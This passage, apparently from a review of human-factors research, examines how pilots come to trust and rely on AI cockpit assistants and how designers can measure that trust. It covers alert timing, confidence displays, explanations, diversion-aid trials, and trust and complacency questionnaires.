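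Zhang and colleagues explain the pilots' attitude through "appropriation", a design research term for adapting a tool to uses its designers did not foresee. Pilots wanted to use the assistant in their own decision-making without focusing mainly on whether it was correct. Five wanted to hide airports they had ruled out, and five liked being able to plan ahead with the tool during normal flight. One pilot, who had diverted four or five times in twelve years, doubted that colleagues would be open to using a tool for the first time in an emergency. Zhang and colleagues present these features as ideas to test, since the pilots only watched demonstrations.

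Developers can't guarantee that each prediction will be right, but they can guarantee a measured error rate for particular aircraft, airports and types of approach, and make the assistant visibly inactive outside those conditions, as SafeTeam plans to do. This matters more on approach than in a diversion because crews have less time. The airports in the diversion mock-ups were 20 to 40 minutes away, whereas STABILIZE leaves a crew about 25 seconds before the gate.

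### Auto-GCAS, a system that pilots first resisted

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) on the US Air Force's F-16 fighter has a record of real-world use. When it calculates that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it takes control, rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and hands control back. It is not an advisory system and uses no machine learning, but pilots can switch it off, so it protects only those who leave it on.

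*Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides from the Australian Society of Air Safety Investigators (ASASI), describes "fierce resistance" from pilots during the development of a collision-prevention system, which began in 1983 or earlier. The designers therefore put doing no harm first, not interfering with the mission second, and preventing collisions third.

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes flight tests that the developers ran to find out what pilots would regard as interference. Pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, so that the developers could tell whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. Once pilots have passed the point where they would pull up themselves, an automatic recovery no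 longer seems needless to them. The time between that point and the last moment when a maximum-performance recovery would still clear the ground is called the "nuisance budget", and the system has to act within it.

The developers ranked avoiding interference with the pilot above preventing collisions, but this sacrificed little protection, since they still designed the system to prevent up to 98% of past accidents of this kind. This was possible because the pilot doesn't have to be persuaded first, and the computer has to predict the aircraft's path only a short way ahead.

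An approach assistant has neither advantage. Its designers could still measure its nuisance budget by having pilots fly fast approaches and recording when they begin to slow down without help. If most crews act only when it is too late to be stable at the gate, an earlier alert could help many of them. If most act just before it is too late, any alert that leaves time to correct the approach will seem needless to most crews, and the designers would do better to build a prompt to go around.

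Lyons and colleagues also surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base about what shaped their trust in the system. The main factor was the system's ability to avoid false alarms. The others were its reliability in tests, two arrows on the head-up display that move together as a recovery approaches, and a pull-up manoeuvre that matched the pilots' own training. These are the pilots' own explanations. All 15 knew the same system, so the study could not compare their trust with that of pilots whose system gave more false alarms.

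Test pilots also know far more about how a system works than the squadron pilots who receive it later. Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* describes a planned four-year field study of how operational pilots' trust develops. Hobbs and Li (2023), drawing on published research about Auto-GCAS, report in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* that operators come to view a system more favourably as they see it behave the way others had explained. But in one study a pilot said that a single mistake would probably lead pilots to switch Auto-GCAS off.

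Hobbs and Li also write that people generally begin by assuming automation is perfect and lose trust when it errs. Pilots' early resistance to Auto-GCAS does not fit that pattern, perhaps because they had to let the system take the controls.

The lives the system has saved cannot explain why pilots first accepted it, since each save required a pilot who had already left it on. The Air Force had confirmed four saves by May 2017, and by 2023 the system had saved 13 pilots. ASASI lists the four saves separately from the factors that fostered trust: interviews and surveys of pilots, visibility, transparent design and repeated revision. The test pilots' main reasons did not include saves either. News of a save may well persuade pilots to keep the system on, but neither source measured its effect.

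An approach assistant would be less likely to produce stories like those of pilots saved by Auto-GCAS. Those pilots know the system saved them, but a crew that heeds STABILIZE and crosses the gate within limits can't tell whether the alert prevented an accident.

### The pilots' associations and the developers

Pilots' associations also help decide whether an assistant succeeds. In their joint position paper, ECA and IFALPA accept AI in the cockpit on several conditions. A system must leave the choice to the pilot and let pilots override any automation that acts on its output. It should also meet the same certification standards as other aircraft systems, which in their view rules out "black box" systems whose reasoning nobody can trace. They also fear that unclear liability could influence what pilots do if they share decisions with a system.

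SafeTeam begins its case for the assistant with accident data. The airline association IATA counted 292 accidents from 2015 to 2019, and an unstable approach contributed to 17% of them. Existing systems can alert crews that an approach is already unstable, but crews still go around too rarely. SafeTeam expects an earlier prediction to help crews correct the approach or prepare to go around, and to save time and fuel. The accident figures show that unstable approaches are a problem worth solving, but they don't show that pilots would act on the prediction.

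SafeTeam and the pilot associations ECA and IFALPA agree that the pilot should keep full authority, but they are more likely to disagree about data. SafeTeam wants to retrain the assistant regularly on airlines' flight data monitoring records. ECA and IFALPA say that pilots consented to this monitoring for safety purposes only. They want AI developers to obtain pilots' collective consent before using the records, and to compensate them for any commercial benefit. A developer who ignores these demands could build an accurate model that the pilots' own association opposes. Some workshop participants also wanted to feed the model each pilot's experience and stress levels, though SafeTeam noted that data protection would make it difficult or impossible to use crew records.

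Pil

ot associations and individual pilots sometimes want different things. ECA and IFALPA ask for a stated level of confidence with each option, while pilots in the workshops asked not to be shown numbers or percentages. A designer could satisfy both by showing confidence as one of a few colour-coded levels, but should test this with line pilots first.

It is also unclear whether the SafeClouds model counts as a black box, because the position paper gives no test for how much explanation is enough.

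### Does confidence in the predictions drive adoption?

*The Evolution of AI on the Commercial Flight Deck* (Miller, Holley and Halawi, 2023) gives reason to doubt developers' common assumption that pilots will adopt an assistant once they believe its predictions. In preliminary results from its survey, 29 of 42 pilots (69%) believed that AI provides reliable results, but only 13 (31%) were comfortable relying on it for important decisions. At least 16 pilots therefore thought AI was reliable but were not comfortable relying on it for such decisions. The questions were about AI in general, and anyone who described themselves as a pilot could answer. The survey also did not measure use, so it cannot show whether trust is correlated with adoption or causes it. Most of the pilots (64%) disagreed that advertising increased their trust in AI, which supports the associations' objection to treating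 trust as a branding exercise.

Even pilots who believe a system is accurate may switch off its alerts if they find them needless, as the Hageland crew perhaps did. Pilots may also have to use a system they don't fully trust. Miller and colleagues note that pilots did not fully trust the first ground proximity warning systems, but American airlines had to install them and crews eventually had a legal duty to respond. Trust probably matters most for tools that pilots are free to ignore, as the warnings from the workshops and the test pilots suggest.

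Even where trust and use rise together, use may be causing the trust. Four of the eight pilots in the diversion study said they would need to get used to the tool in normal flight before relying on it in an emergency. Trust also changes with circumstances, according to Wang et al. (2025), who reviewed more than 200 hours of test flights with an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot. A single survey before an assistant enters service is therefore a poor guide to whether pilots will still be using it a year later.

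Pilots will also have little experience to base their confidence on. If a pilot flies 300 approaches a year at an airline where 4% are unstable, the SafeClouds model, at the precision and recall from its offline test, would give that pilot seven or eight alerts a year, about one of them false. Roughly two in three pilots would see at least one false alert in the first year. If one were enough to make a pilot mute the assistant, most pilots would mute it within that year, even though the great majority of its alerts were correct. The Newark model at six miles would give the same pilot about 53 false alerts a year.

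Airlines can prepare pilots for the assistant's mistakes by telling them the expected error rate during training. They could also use that training to test whether confidence in the assistant makes pilots more likely to use it. Half of the pilots, chosen at random, would learn the assistant's record at their own airline, and the rest would receive only the standard instructions. Both groups would get the same alerts, so if more of the informed pilots still had the assistant on after six months, the information would be the likely reason. Giving both groups a questionnaire would show whether the information had this effect by changing pilots' confidence.

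## Choosing when the assistant speaks and what it says

Instructors can tell pilots how often an assistant is wrong on average, but in flight the crew has only the message on the display. Designers choose when that message appears, how specific it is, whether it includes a confidence level or a reason, and whether it proposes an action. Most trials that compare these options using professional pilots concern diversions to another airport, which usually leave a crew minutes to think. STABILIZE leaves far less time, so the trials' results apply to it only in part.

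### Early or late

Pilots tend to want early messages, even though these are less precise. *User-Centered Design of an Intelligent Pilot Advisory System for Non-Emergency Scenarios* (Ternus, 2024) tested an experimental assistant from the German Aerospace Center (DLR) that monitors the route and destination and reports changes. On a simulated flight from Madrid to Munich, 18 pilots were warned of severe weather more than an hour ahead. None of them acted on the warning immediately, but all said they would rather know early so that they could plan. Pilots in the STABILIZE trial also asked for an earlier and more specific message.

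But the two cases differ because a weather notice describes existing or approaching weather, while an aircraft that is fast ten miles from the runway may be flying as its crew intends.

In *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, Zhang and Reicherts (2025) review their own research on AI advice. Advice given at the start of someone's thinking can help them get going, but it can also fix them on its answer. Once people have settled on a plan, they find it hard to accommodate advice that contradicts it. Zhang and Reicherts think the best time to give advice is when a person has a rough idea and is still weighing it. Part of their evidence comes from people choosing investments, so it can't show how far out a cockpit alert should sound, but a crew has probably decided how to slow down well before four miles.

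A designer can also divide the message into stages. On the DLR study's other flight, from Dublin, pilots received a notification of strong crosswind at Munich when they were 240 nautical miles away, and a warning at 225 miles that the wind exceeded the company's limit. Most began preparing for a possible diversion and watched how the wind developed, while three decided to divert. An approach assistant could show a quiet note at six miles and a caution at four if the prediction still held. The crew would need less time to understand the caution, but would see more notes about problems that did not develop.

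Pilots in the DLR study often overlooked a new message when only the number on an icon changed, but several found the pop-ups distracting. They also disagreed about sound. Eight wanted it only for warnings, six wanted it for notifications and warnings, one wanted it for every message, and three wanted none.

### Naming the problem, its cause or the remedy

The message STABILIZE is phrased as a command, but it doesn't tell the pilot what is wrong or what to do about it. A more specific message could state the cause, such as excess speed, or the remedy, such as a go-around.

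An alert that states its cause saves the crew from having to look for it. An experimental display for NASA's Emergency Landing Planner, software that ranks runways for a diversion by risk, showed the reasons for its ratings. *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust* (Ho, Koltai and Johnson, 2014) gives the example of a runway rated unacceptable because the landing crosswind was too high, which a pilot can compare with the reported wind in seconds. One of the 12 commercial pilots who tried the display said it "helped me catch something that I would have otherwise missed".

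This is harder with a learned classifier. The planner calculates separate risks for the route, the approach and the runway, so its message names a factor that lowered the rating. A STABILIZE prediction, however, may rest partly on inputs that no pilot can change. Designers could let the classifier decide whether to give an alert and use a simple rule to choose the words, such as naming the parameter furthest from its usual value at that distance. Pilots could then check that parameter, but the rule could pick the wrong one.

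Telling pilots how to respond is quicker than only reporting the problem, but riskier. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had 27 pilots each fly 20 simulated approaches in icing conditions. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that reported the icing condition, and nine had a command display that told them what to do. Both displays improved the pilots' handling when the information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, pilots with a display did worse than those without one, especially if they had the command display or the type of icing was unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that a status display may be the better choice unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

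This is likely because a pilot who reads a diagnosis still has to choose a response, and may notice while doing so that the diagnosis does not fit. TCAS gives commands despite this risk because two aircraft on a collision course have no time for diagnosis and must move in compatible directions. A command is also fairly easy to justify when following a wrong one does little harm, as with a needless go-around, which crews train for. A wrong command to extend flaps or cut power close to the ground could be much more serious.

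### A bare alert, a confidence level or an explanation

The best evidence for showing pilots the assistant's confidence comes from another icing trial. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural network that helped them detect and handle icing. Half knew only how reliable the network was overall, while the others received continuous updates on its confidence. The second group had significantly fewer icing-related stalls, estimated the network's accuracy better, and were more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work. Reversing matters because a stall caused by ice on the tail requires largely the opposite recovery from a wing stall, so persisting with the wrong one makes things worse.

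Some of an assistant's alerts can be much less reliable than its overall accuracy suggests. Suppose that 85 of an assistant's 100 alerts are true. It gives 80 of them with high confidence, and 95% of those are true, but only 45% of the other 20 are. A pilot who knows only the 85% average will treat all the alerts alike. If the display showed the confidence level, the pilot could act at once on the high-confidence alerts and check the rest.

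Stating a confidence level works only if it matches how often the assistant is right. The SafeClouds model's raw output would be a poor choice to display because it may overstate the risk. Pilots must also know what a number refers to. The landing planner's display could state that a pilot had a 34% chance of completing the approach and landing. Ho and colleagues had to explain in training that this meant landing on the first attempt, and that the other 66% was not the chance of a crash. Pilots in the DLR study were unsure how much they would gain from a confidence level, and several thought they would need experience with the system to judge it.

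NASA's studies went on to test giving pilots reasons as well as numbers. Ho and colleagues showed 12 pilots six diversion scenarios on slides. One version gave only the data on each airport, a second added the chance of a successful landing, and a third also gave the reasons for that estimate. Pilots' trust was significantly higher with the reasons than with the data alone, and all 12 preferred the version with reasons.

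In three of the scenarios, the pilots had information that the planner lacked, for example that a passenger was ill. The table shows how closely the pilots' ranking of the airports matched the planner's, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| | Data only | With chance of success | With chance and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner had the same relevant facts as the pilot | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
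| Planner lacked a relevant fact | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.42 |

The rise from 0.16 to 0.42 could be due to chance, but the direction is worrying. Explanations seemed to bring pilots closer to the planner even when they had good grounds to disagree with it, and Ho and colleagues raise the possibility that the explanations were too convincing. A sound argument from incomplete facts can be persuasive, and the reader can't tell from the argument which fact is missing.

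*Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, by Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, reports a later NASA trial that measured pilots' actions as well as their opinions. Twelve airline pilots acted as ground operators who had to find diversions for six aircraft at a time, under time pressure. The software recommended a runway, with the same three levels of detail as before. Trust again rose with the amount of detail, and pilots checked the recommendation less. Those who saw only the recommendation looked up the weather or the approach charts 62–65% of the time. Those who also saw the chance of success did so 28–44% of the time, and adding reasons made little further difference.

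Pilots also used the number to decide when to look at alternatives. When it showed a low risk, they looked at alternatives in about 38% of cases, compared with 74% when they had no number. When it showed a high risk, they did so about three quarters of the time, as often as without it. Checking less when the risk is low is sensible if the number is right. But the recommended runway was always the best one by the software's calculation, so the trial could not show whether pilots who checked less would have missed a bad recommendation. Sadler and colleagues write in their abstract that agreement with the recommendations rose with transparency, but their test found no significant effect.

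Explanations made less difference in the DLR study. Only nine of the 18 pilots could open extra pages giving each message's source, a confidence level and airport details. On the first of the general trust questions, both groups averaged 3.67 out of 5 after one flight and 3.78 after two. Across four trust questionnaires, the groups differed significantly only on whether pilots had enough information to trust the system adequately, and only after the second flight (3.78 against 2.67). That difference is plausible, but with so many questions, one such result could arise by chance.

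Explanations may still be useful despite these results. With nine pilots per group, the study could detect only large differences, and several pilots forgot they could tap a message to open its explanation. The system's output was also scripted, because DLR had not yet built the AI for normal flights. Ternus measured how much pilots trusted the assistant, not whether explanations helped them tell good advice from bad. Pilots were far more positive in interviews. Eight of the nine who had the extra pages said the explanations made them more likely to use the system regularly, so explanations may help adoption even if they hardly change trust scores.

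The pilots particularly valued knowing where the data came from, and they wanted to know how recent it was. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar finding from 32 professional pilots who used a diversion assistant. Seventeen wanted to know exactly what its figures covered, such as whether the fuel remaining at an airport included the final reserve. Only three asked why it gave a particular recommendation. Explaining what the data covers would suit an approach assistant well, because instructors can do it before the flight, and pilots won't read a page of reasons four miles from the runway. A pilot who knows that the model has no access to the controller's speed instructions can quickly work out why STABILIZE has appeared.

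### A finished recommendation or continuous support

The main purpose of Zhang and colleagues' trial was to compare two ways of helping pilots decide. An assistant can present a finished answer when trouble starts, or it can help the crew keep track of their options throughout the flight. Groups of eight pilots each used one of four versions:

- a plain table of nearby airports, with no AI
- the same table with up to three recommended airports, available only in an emergency
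- continuous support, which marked possible problems at each airport in yellow or red during normal flight and adjusted the marks in an emergency, but recommended nothing
- continuous support in normal flight, followed by recommendations in an emergency

Each pilot flew alone in a desktop simulator and dealt with an engine failure after leaving Geneva, a passenger's heart attack over the Atlantic and the closure of Hamburg airport. In the Hamburg case, the assistant recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, but many other aircraft were heading there too and it was running out of room. The assistant did not factor in traffic, and the researchers had told pilots that it used only the information in the table. They counted a pilot as over-reliant for choosing Hanover without thinking about traffic.

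| Version | Over-reliant in the Hamburg case | Average time saved after the engine failure, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 of 8 | – |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 85 seconds |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 99 seconds |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 119 seconds |

Compared with no AI, recommendations clearly made pilots more likely to overlook the traffic. Zhang and Reicherts went beyond the data when they later summarised the trial as showing that continuous support led to less over-reliance than recommendations. With eight pilots in each group, a difference between six and four, or even six and three, could easily be due to chance.

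Continuous support also introduced its own bias, because a red mark can act as a recommendation even if the designer did not intend it as one. The assistant marked slightly wet runways in red, including those at Berlin, which was a good alternative to Hanover. Pilots knew the runways were safe to use but found the colour hard to ignore, and some leaned towards Hanover because of it.

Pilots given only recommendations decided no faster than those given continuous support, because they had to check the recommendations. In the heart attack case, pilots with both forms of help decided 82 seconds sooner on average than those with recommendations alone, although the evidence for this difference is weak (p = 0.07). Many of the pilots with both had already picked Casablanca during normal flight as the place to go if something urgent happened, and the recommendation confirmed their choice. This preparation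 was less useful after the engine failure, because the aircraft flew on for several minutes while pilots secured the engine. It was hardly any use when Hamburg closed, because they had prepared for an emergency that required a quick landing.

Seventeen of the 32 pilots found recommendations helpful or wanted them added, and 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. By contrast, all the pilots accepted the coloured marks in principle. Some suggested that the assistant show its recommendation only after they had decided for themselves. One compared this to a captain who asks for the first officer's opinion before giving his own, so that the first officer doesn't simply agree.

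The number of options matters too. In *Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation*, Hentati, Letouze and colleagues walked six airline pilots through mock-ups of three rerouting assistants. The pilots preferred the one that always offered three routes, but they decided faster with one that offered a single route for minor threats. The researchers suspect that pilots sometimes accepted the single route because it was there. Six pilots are too few to provide more than a hint, but that hint fits what happened with Hanover.

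For an approach assistant, continuous support could be a small mark on the speed scale that shows, from about 15 miles out, how fast the aircraft is likely to be at the gate. The crew would see the trend while they were still planning when to slow down, so a later STABILIZE message would confirm what they had already seen. They would also not have to decide suddenly whether to believe the system. But the mark would add to a crowded display, and pilots might come to watch it instead of working out the descent themselves. No trial described here has tested such a display on approach.

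A larger European project, JARVIS, has tested a cockpit assistant that helps throughout a flight. According to *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, an article from the European Commission's research news service CORDIS, DLR ran the tests with 21 commercial pilots between 29 September and 30 October 2025. Collins Aerospace and Boeing developed the assistant, called AIR-DA. It followed the pilots' radio exchanges with controllers during taxi and take-off, supported their decisions in cruise, and helped them prepare for arrival. Each pilot flew all three phases once with the assistant and once without. The researchers tracked where the pilots looked, recorded their strategic decisions, assessed their workload and situational awareness, and asked how much they trusted the assistant.

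The JARVIS team was still evaluating the data when CORDIS published its article. Comparing each pilot's performance with and without the assistant is a strong design if about half the pilots flew with it first, because people do better in a situation they have already met. One of the trial's stated questions is how much pilots need to know about the AI to trust it sufficiently. The comparison can show whether the assistant as a whole helps, but not which message, colour or explanation made the difference.

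### When the advice is wrong

All these choices affect how readily pilots follow an assistant. Suppose a clearer message raises the share of alerts they heed from 40% to 60%. With the SafeClouds model's offline precision of 85%, pilots would heed 17 more true alerts and 3 more false ones out of every 100 alerts. With the Newark model's estimated precision of 13% at an ordinary airline, they would heed about 3 more true alerts and 17 more false ones.

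*A Pilot Study*, by Arnold, Robertson and colleagues, describes a 2025 simulator trial in which 23 volunteer pilots flew a heavily loaded light aircraft out of Telluride, a mountain airport in Colorado, on a very hot day. Some flew with LISA, an agent that compares the state of the aircraft with past accidents and gives short alerts without being asked. Eleven flew with Claude 3 Opus, a general language model that had access to aircraft manuals and other aviation material and answered questions by voice or text.

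On the first flight, the engine was not giving full power, so the only right decision was to abandon the take-off. All 11 pilots with the language model took off and crashed, while 80% of those with LISA avoided the accident. On the second flight, the engine worked, but pilots had to choose the safer runway, set the flaps correctly and climb carefully. All the pilots with LISA cleared the mountains, compared with 4 of the 11 with the language model.

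Nine of those 11 didn't consult the language model on the second flight because they had lost patience with it on the first. The other two asked about flaps and got advice to lower them slightly, which is right for most training aircraft but wrong for this one in those conditions. Both followed the advice and crashed. Arnold and colleagues conclude that the wrong answer contributed to the accidents, partly by settling doubts that might have led a pilot to check the manual. That is plausible, but five of the nine pilots who didn't consult the model also crashed, so the other two may have crashed even without the advice.

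The trial is weaker evidence for LISA than the survival figures suggest. Both flights were dangerous and recreated the kind of accident LISA's designers had built it to recognise, so the trial could not show how many needless alerts it would give on ordinary flights. Unlike the language model, LISA gave alerts unprompted, kept them short and drew on accident reports, and nobody can tell which of these differences helped most. The paper does not give the size of the LISA group. Subtracting 11 from 23 leaves 12, but 80% of 12 is not a whole number, perhaps because the results leave out pilots who declined to fly. Many of the volunteers held only a private licence, and Claude 3 Opus dates from early 2024, so the trial is no guide to how often a current model would give an airline crew wrong advice.

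One inexperienced pilot deliberately ignored LISA's advice and afterwards blamed it for not preventing the accidents. This pilot would have benefited from complying more, but the two who asked about flaps would have been better off complying less. To find out whether a new message is an improvement, a designer therefore has to test it with both right and wrong advice.

### The choices compared

| Choice | Benefit | Cost |
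|---|---|---|
| Early message | Time to plan and correct | Lower precision; more messages that come to nothing |
| Late message | More often right | The crew may have settled on a plan, or be able only to go around |
| General message | Short; cannot name the wrong cause | The crew has to search for the reason |
| Named cause | Quick to check | Misleading if wrong; may be something pilots cannot change |
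| Command | Fastest to follow | Most harmful when wrong |
| Confidence level | Pilots can treat strong and weak alerts differently | Needs accurate probabilities; a reassuring number reduces checking |
| Explanation | Pilots want it, and it may raise trust | Takes time to read; may make incomplete advice persuasive |
| Finished recommendation | Can confirm a plan quickly | Pilots may overlook what the system leaves out |
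| Continuous support | The crew can have a plan before trouble starts | Clutter; colours can bias the choice; less useful after an interruption |

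## Measuring trust and reliance

A designer comparing two versions of a message can use questionnaires to measure what pilots think of an assistant, logs to record what they do with it, and eye trackers to record where they look. These methods can give conflicting results. In the joystick experiment, for example, students whose aid often gave false alerts accepted nearly all the true ones but responded slowly, so counting acceptances alone would have hidden their doubts.

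### The standard trust questionnaire

In 2000 Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published the Trust in Automation Scale, which became the most widely used questionnaire of its kind. Five of its 12 statements express distrust, such as "I am wary of the system", and the other seven express trust or familiarity, such as "The system is dependable". People rate each statement from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). To get a single score, researchers subtract each distrust rating from 8, so that a high number always means trust, and then average all 12.

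*Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998) explains where the statements came from. Seven students of linguistics or English judged whether 138 words were related to trust. Another 120 students rated how closely 96 words were related to trust or distrust. Thirty more compared the 30 highest-rated words in pairs, and the researchers grouped the words these students judged similar and turned the groups into statements. For example, "cruel" and "harm" became "The system's actions will have a harmful or injurious outcome". Only 10 of the 30 students made their comparisons with automated systems in mind.

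Jian and colleagues developed their trust scale without having anyone rate a system they had used. They called the scale "proposed" and wanted others to validate it by making a system worse and checking that people both relied on it less and scored it lower. Expert reviewers in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025) find it unclear whether anyone tested the finished statements during development, or only the words they were based on.

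*Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?*, by Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, reports that the survey is skewed towards positive ratings. An airline should therefore not read a score of 5 as approval. The skew matters less when a designer uses the survey to compare two versions of an alert.

*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a more thorough validation. In two studies, 540 Americans recruited online read about an AI product, such as a self-driving car, that performed well or badly, or treated its users fairly or unfairly. Scores were 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations higher for the better versions, so the scale can detect large differences. But the participants didn't use the products, and two wordings of a cockpit message will differ far less than a good self-driving car and a bad one.

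### A shorter scale

Pilots can't fill in 12 ratings during an approach, and stopping to do so might change how they use the assistant. The same validation project therefore produced a three-item version, in which people rate only how confident they feel in the assistant, how reliable they consider it and how much they trust it. In two further studies with 362 people, this version separated good products from bad ones and predicted intention to use them about as well as the full scale.

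Its internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha, which cannot exceed 1) was 0.97. With three items, this implies an average correlation of about 0.9 between pairs, so people are in effect answering one question three times. The score is therefore steady but narrow, since it leaves out wariness and familiarity.

Another option is a questionnaire Körber published in 2019. *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), a review in the HRI Scale Database, reports that the questionnaire has been tested for both reliability and validity, but that two of its items were added only after the analysis.

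### Is distrust the opposite of trust?

Combining all 12 ratings into one score assumes that distrust is just low trust. Jian and colleagues based this assumption on the finding that the more closely students associated a word with trust in automation, the less closely other students associated it with distrust (a correlation of −0.95). However, this shows only that the words have opposite meanings. A person can still both trust and distrust the same system, for example by believing an assistant's alerts but doubting that its silence means there is no problem.

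When people rate systems rather than words, their answers tend to form two groups, one for the trust statements and one for the distrust statements. The 2025 validation found this pattern, as had two earlier analyses. *Psychometric properties of the Chinese version* also reports it, from samples of 310 and 508 adults. Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, cites an analysis that concluded trust and distrust might be independent.

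The wording of the scale could produce the same pattern. All the distrust statements are negative, and some people skim the page or agree with most of what they read. Someone who ticked 6 on every line would score (7 × 6 + 5 × 2) ÷ 12 = 4.3 once the five distrust ratings were reversed from 6 to 2. That is near the middle of the scale, even though the person would seem to both trust and distrust the system strongly. The 2025 validation could not rule out this explanation. Adding a statement such as "I have no confidence in the system" could test it. If people's ratings of that statement moved with their ratings of the other negative statements rather than with "I am confident in the system", the wording would be the likelier cause.

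Until researchers settle whether trust and distrust are distinct, a trial should report their averages separately. The item "I am wary of the system" needs particular care because it fell into both the trust and distrust groups in the first of the 2025 studies. The SafeClouds model misses almost half of unstable approaches, so a pilot is right to be wary when it gives no alert, yet the usual scoring lowers that pilot's total trust score.

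### What air traffic controllers thought of a trust index

EUROCONTROL developed a questionnaire, the SHAPE Automation Trust Index (SATI), for simulations of new air traffic control tools. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* (Goillau, Kelly and colleagues, 2003) describes it as a set of modules. Controllers mark their overall trust from 0 to 100% before and after a simulation run. They then rate the tool on seven dimensions: reliability, accuracy, understanding, faith, liking, familiarity and robustness. Other modules cover the importance of each dimension, trust in colleagues and pilots, and the reasons for any change in trust.

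The developers tried the trust measure with 4 controllers and then with 20. The controllers could complete it, but many objected to measuring trust by degrees, because a trust level of, say, 57% meant nothing to them. In a supplementary questionnaire, 78% agreed that they either trusted automation or did not, and 78% said they had various degrees of confidence in it. Goillau and colleagues therefore proposed yes-or-no questions about trust and graded questions about confidence.

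The controllers also suggested better questions, such as "Would you work live traffic with these tools?" An airline could similarly ask pilots whether they would leave an alert on during their next passenger flight. Another lesson was to use a separate questionnaire for each tool, because people tend to rate a whole system as low as the part they trust least.

Questions about acceptable failure rates were less useful. Controllers answered "never" or "once per year". Neville Moray, a psychologist who advised on the index, recommended also asking controllers how many failures they had experienced in the past month, to see whether their standard came from experience or wishful thinking.

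The developers could not check SATI scores against performance, because one simulation had too few controllers and the other had technical problems. The version they proposed in 2003 was untested, and EUROCONTROL revised it in 2007. In 2014, *Adapting a Human–Automation Trust Scale to an Air Traffic Management Environment* described air traffic management as still lacking a validated standard for measuring trust.

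### Complacency scales

Complacency scales measure a person's general tendency to monitor automation too little, so researchers can use them before pilots have used the assistant. The original scale, from 1993, has 16 statements about technologies such as cash machines. Merritt and colleagues gave the 12 published statements to 475 people online but could not reproduce the four groups of answers that the scale's developers had found with 139 people.

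The replacement scale has 10 statements and gives two scores, one for the use of automation to reduce workload and one for attitudes to monitoring. One of the monitoring statements is "Constantly monitoring an automated system's performance is a waste of time." Participants also estimated how often they would check the automation in five imagined situations when they were busy. Those who thought monitoring less necessary tended to say they would check less often (r = −0.38). The workload score (r = −0.07) and the old scale (r = −0.08) were almost unrelated to these estimates.

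A high score on the monitoring scale means less willingness to monitor, although one passage in the paper states the result the other way round. The correlation accounts for about 14% of the variation in what people said they would do, and nobody monitored a real system. A trial could use such a scale to check that its groups of pilots are similar at the start, but the scale is too weak a basis for selecting pilots and can't show whether a particular assistant makes them complacent.

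### Asking only once

Most researchers give the long trust scale only at the end of a task, so they can't see how trust changed along the way. Wiczorek and Meyer asked students to rate their trust out of 5 after training and again after 200 decisions. Trust in the 90% system stayed at about 3.3. Trust in the 70% system fell from 2.5 to 2.3, a small but statistically significant drop that a single rating would not have shown.

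Something other than the assistant can also shape a first impression. The 20 controllers who tried SATI had just been through a week of technical problems with the simulation, so their trust was low before they rated anything. A rise in the 12-item score may also reflect experience alone. If a pilot's rating for "I am familiar with the system" goes from 1 to 7, the score rises by half a point even if no other rating changes.

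Repeated questions interrupt the task and draw pilots' attention to trust. A reasonable compromise would be to ask for a three-item rating after training, after the first false alert and after some months of use.

### Measuring what pilots do

| Measure | How to take it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance rate | Count the alerts after which pilots do what the alert calls for within a set time | Some pilots would have acted anyway |
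| Response time | Time the first control input or spoken decision | It leaves out pilots who never respond, and a slow response may be a sensible check |
| Checking raw data | Log the pages that pilots open, or record their glances at instruments | Pilots also look at the speed in order to correct it |
| Overriding | Count the recommendations that pilots change or reject | Rejecting wrong advice is good use of the system |
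| Switching off | Record when and for how long the alert is off | Pilots may find the alert needless rather than wrong |

A compliance rate depends heavily on how compliance is defined, as the radar studies of TCAS showed, and it needs a baseline. Suppose pilots slow down after 70% of alerts, but also slow down on 50% of comparable approaches without an alert. The alert has changed the outcome on about 20 approaches in 100, not 70. Likewise, agreement with an assistant doesn't show trust, because the pilot may have reached the same conclusion alone.

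Wiczorek and Meyer built a baseline into their measure. The students' unaided decisions showed how ready each one was to reject a product. Signal detection theory expresses this readiness as a criterion:

*c* = −½ × [*z*(share of faulty products rejected) + *z*(share of sound products rejected)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, and a lower *c* means a student is more ready to reject products. Compliance is *c* without the aid minus *c* when the aid shows a red cue. For example, a student who rejects 80% of faulty products and 20% of sound ones has a *c* of 0. If a red cue raises these shares to 95% and 50%, *c* falls to −0.82 and compliance is 0.82. Reliance on silence is the opposite shift, towards accepting products when the cue is green. Average compliance by group was 0.8 and 1.1 with the better system, and 0.5 and 0.6 with the worse one.

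A more effective message can lengthen the average response time if it persuades hesitant pilots to respond and they do so slowly. Reporting the share of pilots who respond within 5, 10 and 20 seconds avoids this problem.

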